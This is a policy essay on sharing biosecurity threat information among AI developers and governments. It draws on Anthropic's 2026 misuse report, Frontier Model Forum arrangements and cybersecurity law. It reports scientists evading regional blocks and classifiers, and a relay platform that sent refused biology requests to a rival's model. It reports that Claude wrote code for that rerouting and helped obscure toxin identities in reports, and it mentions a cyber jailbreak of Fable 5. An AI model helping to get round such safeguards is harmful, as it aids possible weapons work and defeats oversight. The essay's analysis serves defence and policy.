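# Should frontier AI developers share biosecurity threat information with each other and with governments?

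## What biosecurity threat information is, and what reported misuse cases show

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can help with laboratory science, and some users ask for help with work that could contribute to a biological weapon. The developers also test how much help their models could give with such work. Each company therefore learns things about biological misuse that few people outside it know. People disagree about whether companies should share this information with rivals and governments, through what channels, and whether sharing should be voluntary or required by law.

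Biosecurity threat information comes in three kinds. One is information about users, which includes an account, its payment details and network addresses, and the requests made through it. It can lead to a particular person, but it goes stale quickly if that person opens another account.

Information about safeguards covers ways to get around a model's protections. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a classifier, a separate program that reads exchanges and blocks those on forbidden subjects. A trick that defeats one company's protections may defeat another's, so both rival developers and attackers have good reason to want to know about it. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI described its safeguards but withheld details that could help people evade them.

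Information about capabilities comes mostly from testing, and it has sometimes been shared in unusual ways. In 2023 the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt got accurate instructions from ChatGPT for assembling a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague then carried the unassembled components in a box to a White House meeting, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Another researcher had signed a confidentiality agreement and so would not name the chatbot that had alarmed him, according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons*.

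A rival developer that receives such information can close the same person's account or fix the same weakness. A government can investigate, and can compare a company's suspicion with intelligence that companies don't have. Publishing the information lets outside scientists judge the evidence, but the people under suspicion can read it too. Developers can also receive information from others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists unnamed "intelligence partners" among the sources that alert its investigators. A government that knows which institutes have worked on weapons could tell a company that would otherwise have to guess.

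Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings among companies, governments or researchers. It is usually voluntary, like the agreement that large developers run through the non-profit Frontier Model Forum. Incident reporting means notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law usually requires it. Companies can share suspicions and unfinished findings, but a reporting rule needs a threshold clear enough for a company to recognise when a case crosses it. Some companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

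That line is hard to find in biology because so much of the research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve medicine or defence as well as weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in tiny doses to treat migraines. The report also describes Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even an honest answer from one of them would not have established the work's purpose.

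### Anthropic's September 2026 cases

That report is also the main public evidence of what a developer sees. Anthropic published it on 10 September 2026, and it covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyber attacks to fraud. Its biological section describes five cases. In each, working scientists got round the controls that block access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from regions where the company does not offer it.

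- A scientist sought help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades immunity, and a military research institute was to carry it out.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical.
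- A customer of a reselling service had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposal concerned genes that disable immune defences, with the stated aim of weakening the virus.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them. The declared goal was new painkillers and other drugs, but the catalogue also covered paralytic targets.
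- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the identities of some of them vague in progress reports.

Of the five projects, the classifier stopped only the chikungunya application. It pushed the bird flu work onto weaker models, let the orthopoxvirus application through, and left the venom and toxin projects largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from obtaining known catastrophic weapons, and these were experts working on compounds with plausible medical uses.

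Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not say how many.

### What happened after the chikungunya request

The chikungunya case bears most directly on sharing because it involved more than one developer's models. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant, but the mention of a military institute led Anthropic to investigate. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that keeps no record of content. Its developer knew that the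 scientists disliked refusals and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and gave its findings to the affected AI labs and to government authorities. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partner services that keep no records. The developer then changed the routing to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also advanced, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

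Neither company could have understood this alone. Anthropic held the refused request and knew that others like it went elsewhere. The competitor may have held the rerouted requests, but without Anthropic's findings it had little reason to connect them with a military institute or with a platform built to work around refusals. Gounder noted that Anthropic did not disclose which model received the requests or whether it answered them. If it did answer, Anthropic's refusal achieved very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) had reported that February that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that the same people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

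But Anthropic did share its findings, and the operator returned within days. What the other labs and the authorities did with the findings is not public, so the failure may have been theirs, or they may have received the wrong kind of information. A list of banned accounts does little to stop someone who can register new ones. A description of how the platform works probably stays useful longer, because rebuilding software takes more effort than opening an account.

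Sharing has other limits, however good the information is. It cannot reach a developer that stays outside the arrangement, or a model that people run on their own machines. In a separate case about military software, Anthropic found a China-based user running a self-hosted model alongside Claude. A company also cannot share what it cannot see, and the services that keep no records limited what Anthropic could see. A government could hardly send the police to an institute that works for another state, though after a tip it could watch the institute or raise the matter diplomatically.

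### How much weight the cases can bear

Anthropic chose the cases itself and says the examples in its report "aren't typical misuse". It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with many technical details. It says it did this because the people involved are working scientists, it does not assert that they meant harm, and naming them could put them in danger. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't check the story without those details. Anthropic also had interests of its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* for the Associated Press, reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that its report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. The cases are decent evidence that such things happen, but not a reliable guide to how often.

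Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had read the report before its release, went further than the company, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" exploiting AI. Volz quotes him in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, along with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research. Only Klein's position is defensible on the published evidence.

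Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more doubtful in comments to Gounder. He argued that all the pathogens in the report are endemic somewhere and are current threats to public health, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A link to a military institute also proves little, since the United States military pays for research on diseases that endanger its troops too. The users may have disguised their access to keep their work secret, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or they may have been scientists who simply wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity similarly told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers getting round a regional block to reach the help that American and European colleagues already have.

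Anthropic's own account strengthens this objection. The company banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, and it limited its 30-day search to institutions of states it regards as adversaries. A scientist in Boston doing the same work would have broken no regional rule and would probably not appear in the report. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the 35 research efforts differ from what scientists elsewhere ask of Claude.

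However, Koblentz's doubts do not count against sharing. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, its funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. A company can look up publications but would need a government's help with much of the rest, which is an argument for sharing information in both directions.

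The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that being able to imagine a catastrophe does not by itself justify regulation, and that policy should rest on empirical data and careful study. The September cases provide some of that evidence. They document real scientists, real evasion and, in some cases, substantial help from the model, but they do not document a weapon or an intention to make one.

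### What other developers have disclosed

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. In remarks that Gounder quotes, he called it bad news that "those efforts were voluntary" and worse that no US policy requires frontier models to be evaluated for biological risks to national security. Gounder added that no US law had required Anthropic to build the classifier or issue the report.

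OpenAI's record illustrates what voluntary disclosure can leave out. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate, according to *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which the law did not require, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI employees had also kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5 after its release. The public learned all of this from journalists and their sources, about a year after the first exchange.

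Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had ever published evidence of the potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Anthropic's report still seems to be the only one with such evidence. The posts on OpenAI's *Security* page up to early October 2026 cover subjects such as cyber security and covert copying of its models, but no biological case. Google's latest survey of misuse, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out two days before Anthropic's report, so Google could not have been responding to it.

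### The cost of a false alarm

OpenAI, which did not alert the authorities, told the Journal that it refers users to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real. In 2025 it had reserved such notices for "egregious cases" of biological misuse. By one account, it refers only 15 to 30 cases of all kinds in a typical year. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, some employees wanted to refer more violent users, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

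A referral can lead to a user's arrest. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in an unrelated case from October 2026, Anthropic told police about a chat in which a woman had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. The alleged threat in that case was explicit, whereas a virologist's grant application contains no threat, and the officer who receives it may be no better able than the company to interpret it.

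A scientist whom a company wrongly reports could lose access to an important research tool, and at several companies at once if they exchange names. The police, an employer or a funder might then question the scientist, who would have no simple way to prove innocence because the research is dual-use. In some countries, the scientist could be in physical danger. These harms are foreseeable, and Anthropic cited the risk of harm when it withheld names, but the September report gives no example of such harm.

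If Anthropic had reported all of the 35 or so research efforts found in the 30-day search to the authorities, most of the reports, or at least 18, would have concerned ordinary civilian science. The share of false alarms would presumably be higher across all the biologists who use Claude, because the company had already singled out this group for its links to adversary states.

Anthropic told Volz that it erred on the side of caution when uncertain, because missing a malicious user could have severe consequences. That reasoning suits a ban, which a company can reverse, better than a report naming a scientist to a government, which it cannot take back. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic kept the names from the public but gave findings to the authorities, and it is unclear from its account whether those findings identified anyone. Companies can share information about safeguards and capabilities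 without accusing anyone, though doing so may carry an information hazard, the risk that true information helps an attacker.

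## What developers have promised and what they have shared

No law required Anthropic to share its chikungunya findings with other AI labs and governments, but the company had made a similar promise three years earlier. In July 2023 it joined Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

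One of the eight commitments was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". It covered trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards, which is broad enough to include every kind of biosecurity threat information, including information about suspect users. But it didn't specify when or how much companies would share. The most concrete step they agreed to was to establish or join a forum for sharing, which a company could do without ever sharing anything.

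### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

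Four of the indicators concern information sharing, and the scores on them are far apart.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 (100%) |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) |
| Shares information with governments | 2 (12.5%) |

The perfect score means little because every company earned it by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency set up, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government any non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Those agreements gave the institute real access, but they are not evidence that either company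 had ever reported a suspicious user.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise either. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and some may have shared a good deal in confidence, which is how most people would want them to handle biological information. But nobody had the job of checking, so outsiders can't tell a company that shared discreetly from one that shared nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to meet it. They also cite a 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories directly and also found less progress on information sharing than on technical work such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

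### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The six highest scorers in the study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum has come closest to delivering what the companies promised in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the month they signed the commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year in which the Forum worked out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the sharing is voluntary, only member firms take part, and it covers three categories:

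- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its protections. Examples are jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts at "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". Members may share information about potential threat actors, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
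- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

The agreement also restricts how a company may use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. They include improving threat detection and safeguards, evaluating models, planning for incidents and doing safety research, and several carry a condition such as "solely for safety and security purposes". The restriction makes sense among competitors, because a company would be unlikely to tell a rival how it discovered that its model was unusually good at virology if the rival could use that knowledge to build a better product.

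However, the nine uses do not include passing a tip to the police, a health agency or an intelligence service. A member that hears about a suspect scientist from another member can search its own accounts for that person, but it is unclear from the list whether it may then tell a government, which could investigate the person.

In February 2026 the Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which states that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their models' security. Most relevant to biology, the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, along with datasets for testing them. These resources address a problem that was obvious in Anthropic's September cases, where its classifier had let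 through most of the expert work with plausible medical uses.

The report gives no numbers, and readers cannot learn from it how many exchanges concerned biology, how many concerned a particular user, or whether all six companies contributed. The agreement's text isn't public either. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates, none of which is the agreement. Keeping the content of the exchanges secret is easy to defend, but withholding their number is harder to defend, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from hearing that members had exchanged, say, twelve biological warnings in a year. Without even that figure, readers have to trust the organisation that runs the system when it claims that the system works.

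The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments "as needed". In May 2026 it still described both as future work.

Members have also pooled evidence more openly, by supporting research that anyone can read. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run with the Forum's support. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main test. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences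 were small enough to be chance. The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and the models in it are now well over a year old. Still, without accusing anyone, it provided more credible information about capabilities than any single company's internal tests could have.

### Whether the agreement covers a suspect scientist

The Forum's definition of a threat concerns attacks on the model, but a biosecurity expert would worry more about attacks on people, and the two do not always happen together.

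Anthropic could have shared its findings in the chikungunya case under the agreement, because the platform got round both Claude's refusals and the regional block, and evading the block is unauthorised access. The same is true of the other four cases in its September report, whose users also evaded the block.

Suppose instead that a virologist in Boston opens an account under her own name and asks plain questions about the same experiment. She hasn't broken in or manipulated anything. If the model helps her, the company could tell other members that its model can give such help, but that category covers what a model can do, not who asked. Read literally, the agreement doesn't cover her biological project, even though the project is the only reason to worry about her.

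This reading may be too strict. The Forum describes biological risk as one of the main risks the agreement is meant to manage, and it gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share. A lawyer could also argue that any use that breaks a company's terms, such as work on a weapon, is unauthorised. The members may have agreed on that view, and the agreement's unpublished text may state it explicitly.

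The Forum could remove the doubt by adding a category for serious attempts at biological misuse, whether or not the user evaded any controls. But evasion is some evidence that a user has something to hide, and without that evidence a company would be giving a scientist's name to five competitors because of her research subject alone.

### What governments receive

Governments mostly receive access to models. The agreements that earned OpenAI and Anthropic their point in the 2025 study let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, assess their models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models to assess for capabilities and security before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint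 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that included biological capabilities.

Government testing before release is a good way to share information about capabilities and safeguards, because the government can examine the model directly rather than depend on what a company chooses to disclose. But it cannot show who will misuse the model afterwards. The published descriptions of these agreements cover models and testing, and do not mention regular reporting of suspicious users.

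The US government widened its access to unreleased AI models in June 2026. An executive order encouraged developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a new model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order made participation voluntary, and the framework behind it is confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written in September by a group of AI policy advocates, asks President Trump to publish the framework.

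Britain has since added a body devoted to biology, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced on 24 October with £100 million from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as computing, credits for using their models, access to their most capable relevant models, and technical help. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. The Lab will first work to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

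The announcement does not mention receiving reports of misuse. The Lab could still become useful for this, since it will employ people who understand both virology and AI models and will keep close ties to government agencies. However, it will be an independent non-profit that relies on two developers for much of its support. Scientists might also be slower to work with it if they thought it was judging their colleagues.

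### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Events that same summer gave companies a reason to be careful about what they tell governments. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which belongs to the Forum and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that could draw out information useful in a cyber attack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

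The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), published by ABC News.

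Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company described the jailbreak as narrow, saying that it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that it had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the release.

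The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. An administration official claimed that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An unnamed source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* claimed that Anthropic had completed the government's tests and received its approval to release Fable. If the source is right, cooperating with the government's testers did not protect the company.

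The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. The dispute was about cyber security, but a company that finds a biological weakness in its model would have to consider the same risk. In May the Frontier Model Forum had warned that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear a regulatory penalty or a competitive disadvantage, and within a month Anthropic suffered both. The Forum's rules on permitted uses could not have helped, because they apply only to companies that receive information, and Amazon had found the jailbreak itself.

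The June order's effect on sharing probably depends on what a company would be disclosing. Reporting a suspicious user carries little risk for the company, because suspicion falls on the user. Reporting that its own model can help with dangerous biology, or that a simple trick defeats its safeguards, invites officials to ask why the model is on sale. The order therefore discourages companies from sharing information about capabilities and weaknesses, which they can share without accusing anyone.

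Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against this. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised the government more testing before release and more information sharing. In September it published the biological cases, including the orthopoxvirus application that its classifier had failed to stop. But Anthropic was under pressure to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while the government could turn its models off again at any time. Its competitors' openness would be a better test, and they had published very little about biological misuse even before June.

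Governments should still be able to act on what companies tell them, since there would be little point in warning a government that could do nothing. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The damage came from the unpredictability of the government's response. If companies knew in advance how serious a flaw had to be before officials would intervene, and how long they would have to fix it, they could disclose most flaws without fearing for the product. Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could form part of such a rule if the government adopted it.

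### The September 2026 Accord

The latest promises are less about sharing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers that include biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

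Under these terms, a company's discoveries about biological misuse would go to its board and perhaps its auditor. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a duty to pass them to a rival or a government. The closest provision is an agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord is therefore weaker on sharing than the 2023 commitment, which specified the information and the recipients.

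The Accord is stronger on checking, the main weakness of the 2023 promises. An outside auditor could establish whether a company had acted on the dangers it found and, if the audit standards included the question, could ask whether it had told anyone. But the Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

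These arrangements also have different members. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. xAI signed the Accord and gives CAISI early access to its models, but does not belong to the Forum and was not among the 2023 signatories. Unless the Forum's planned trial with outside companies includes xAI, a Forum member that spots a dangerous user moving to xAI's models has no agreed channel for warning xAI.

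## What cybersecurity practice and the law allow

A company that wanted to warn xAI about a dangerous user could call, but its lawyers would first want to know whether the user could sue and whether the call might look like collusion between rivals. Banks, hospitals and software firms had the same worries about sharing information on hackers, and the United States addressed those worries through a type of organisation and a law.

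### How companies share cyber threats

Companies, usually in the same industry, exchange threat information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). If a bank finds a malicious program on its network, it can send its ISAC the technical traces, such as the internet address the program contacts or a digital fingerprint of the file. Analysts check the report, add what other members have seen and send out an alert, often without naming the bank. The other banks load the traces into their defences, which can then block the program automatically.

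The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed much of the legal risk of sharing cyber threat information. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with each other or with the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Act also exempts what they give the government from public-records requests and preserves their trade secrets. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

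The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that automatically passes indicators between agencies and companies. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the fall came from one federal agency that stopped contributing. The figure leaves out what companies share directly or through ISACs, so it is a poor measure of the Act's overall effect.

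The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the latest short extension ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants the renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

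Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies that already trust each other seem to keep sharing without legal certainty, but newcomers seem to want it first, and most people who might share biological warnings would be newcomers.

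### What carries over to biology

Information about safeguards fits the cybersecurity model well. The Act's definition of an indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, so a company that shared a jailbreak could probably claim the Act's protection even if someone had used the jailbreak to ask about biological viruses.

The Act is poorly suited to sharing information about a suspect biologist. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that endangers a computer system or the information on it, and excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. A virologist who asks plain questions under her own name does not endanger a computer system. The Act lets officials use a cyber indicator to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but a company must first have such an indicator to send them.

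Biosecurity indicators are also less clear-cut than cybersecurity ones. A file either matches the fingerprint of a known malicious program or it doesn't, and blocking a harmless file by mistake does little damage. A dual-use question about bird flu has no such fingerprint to match, so whoever receives the warning needs a biologist to interpret it.

Biological attacks are also rare. ISAC members see cyber attacks constantly, so they soon learn which warnings are reliable. AI developers might exchange biological warnings for years without learning whether any were correct.

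Orders for synthetic DNA may be the closest thing biology has to a cyber indicator, because suppliers can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no public sign of one by late August 2026, although it noted that some work may not be public.

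### The unfinished AI-ISAC

The same plan proposed an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the department's cybersecurity agency, called it "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date.

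The administration has since set up other groups that do some of the same work. In July 2026 it brought AI developers and operators of essential services together to share software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 12 November a White House task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) doesn't mention an adopted rule. Geller (2026) pointed out in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the cybersecurity agency that had been working on the AI-ISAC was missing from public discussions of the task force.

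The ISAC for the information technology industry (IT-ISAC) thinks the new center is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of the tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. Existing centers already discuss AI threats, and the government can already share what it knows with them. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but its argument is persuasive for cyber attacks.

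The case for using an existing information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is less persuasive for biology, because an ISAC built around network defence would need people who can judge a virology proposal. The AI-ISAC might not have them either, since officials have described its job as watching for cyber threats linked to AI. Adding a small biological team to the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI would probably achieve more than using either ISAC.

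### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to dangerous capabilities in AI models. "Finders", such as a developer's own testers or independent researchers, would report a capability to a "coordinator" in government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them.

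The system would be cheap. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter memo (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

One example in the longer proposal is a freely available biological design tool that becomes markedly better at designing pathogens. Reports would let the government follow the tool's progress and develop countermeasures gradually. The comparison with software is weaker here, because a software maker may fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer. Early warning therefore matters more in biology, but the coordinator would have to keep the information confidential for longer.

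Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Some companies would then report everything to avoid blame, and others would keep quiet for fear that the legal protections would not cover their reports. The proposal also built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. As a fallback, the memo suggested voluntary agreements that would keep reports confidential and out of antitrust cases. Suspicious users are not the main subject of either version, and the memo treats information about them as a separate problem that ISACs might handle.

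### The antitrust objection

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the exchange harmed competition. The companies can then answer that it also helped competition, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

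Developers who tell each other their future prices or release dates can stop competing on them, leaving customers to pay more or wait longer. A warning that someone tried to obtain a pathogen gives developers no reason to raise prices or delay a model. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used similar reasoning in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

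Sharing a warning becomes legally riskier if the companies also agree on how to respond. A joint decision to ban a user can look like a boycott, so each company should make that decision on its own. Companies should also be careful when sharing information about capabilities, because it can show rivals how far their research has progressed.

The antitrust dispute of autumn 2026 was about slowing AI development, not sharing threat information. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf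 of a proposed class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. When *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported the filing, the companies had not commented and the court had not ruled.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and the allegations Huamani describes do not concern warnings about dangerous users. A ruling for the plaintiffs could still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting between rivals.

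Politicians and regulators have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". However, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

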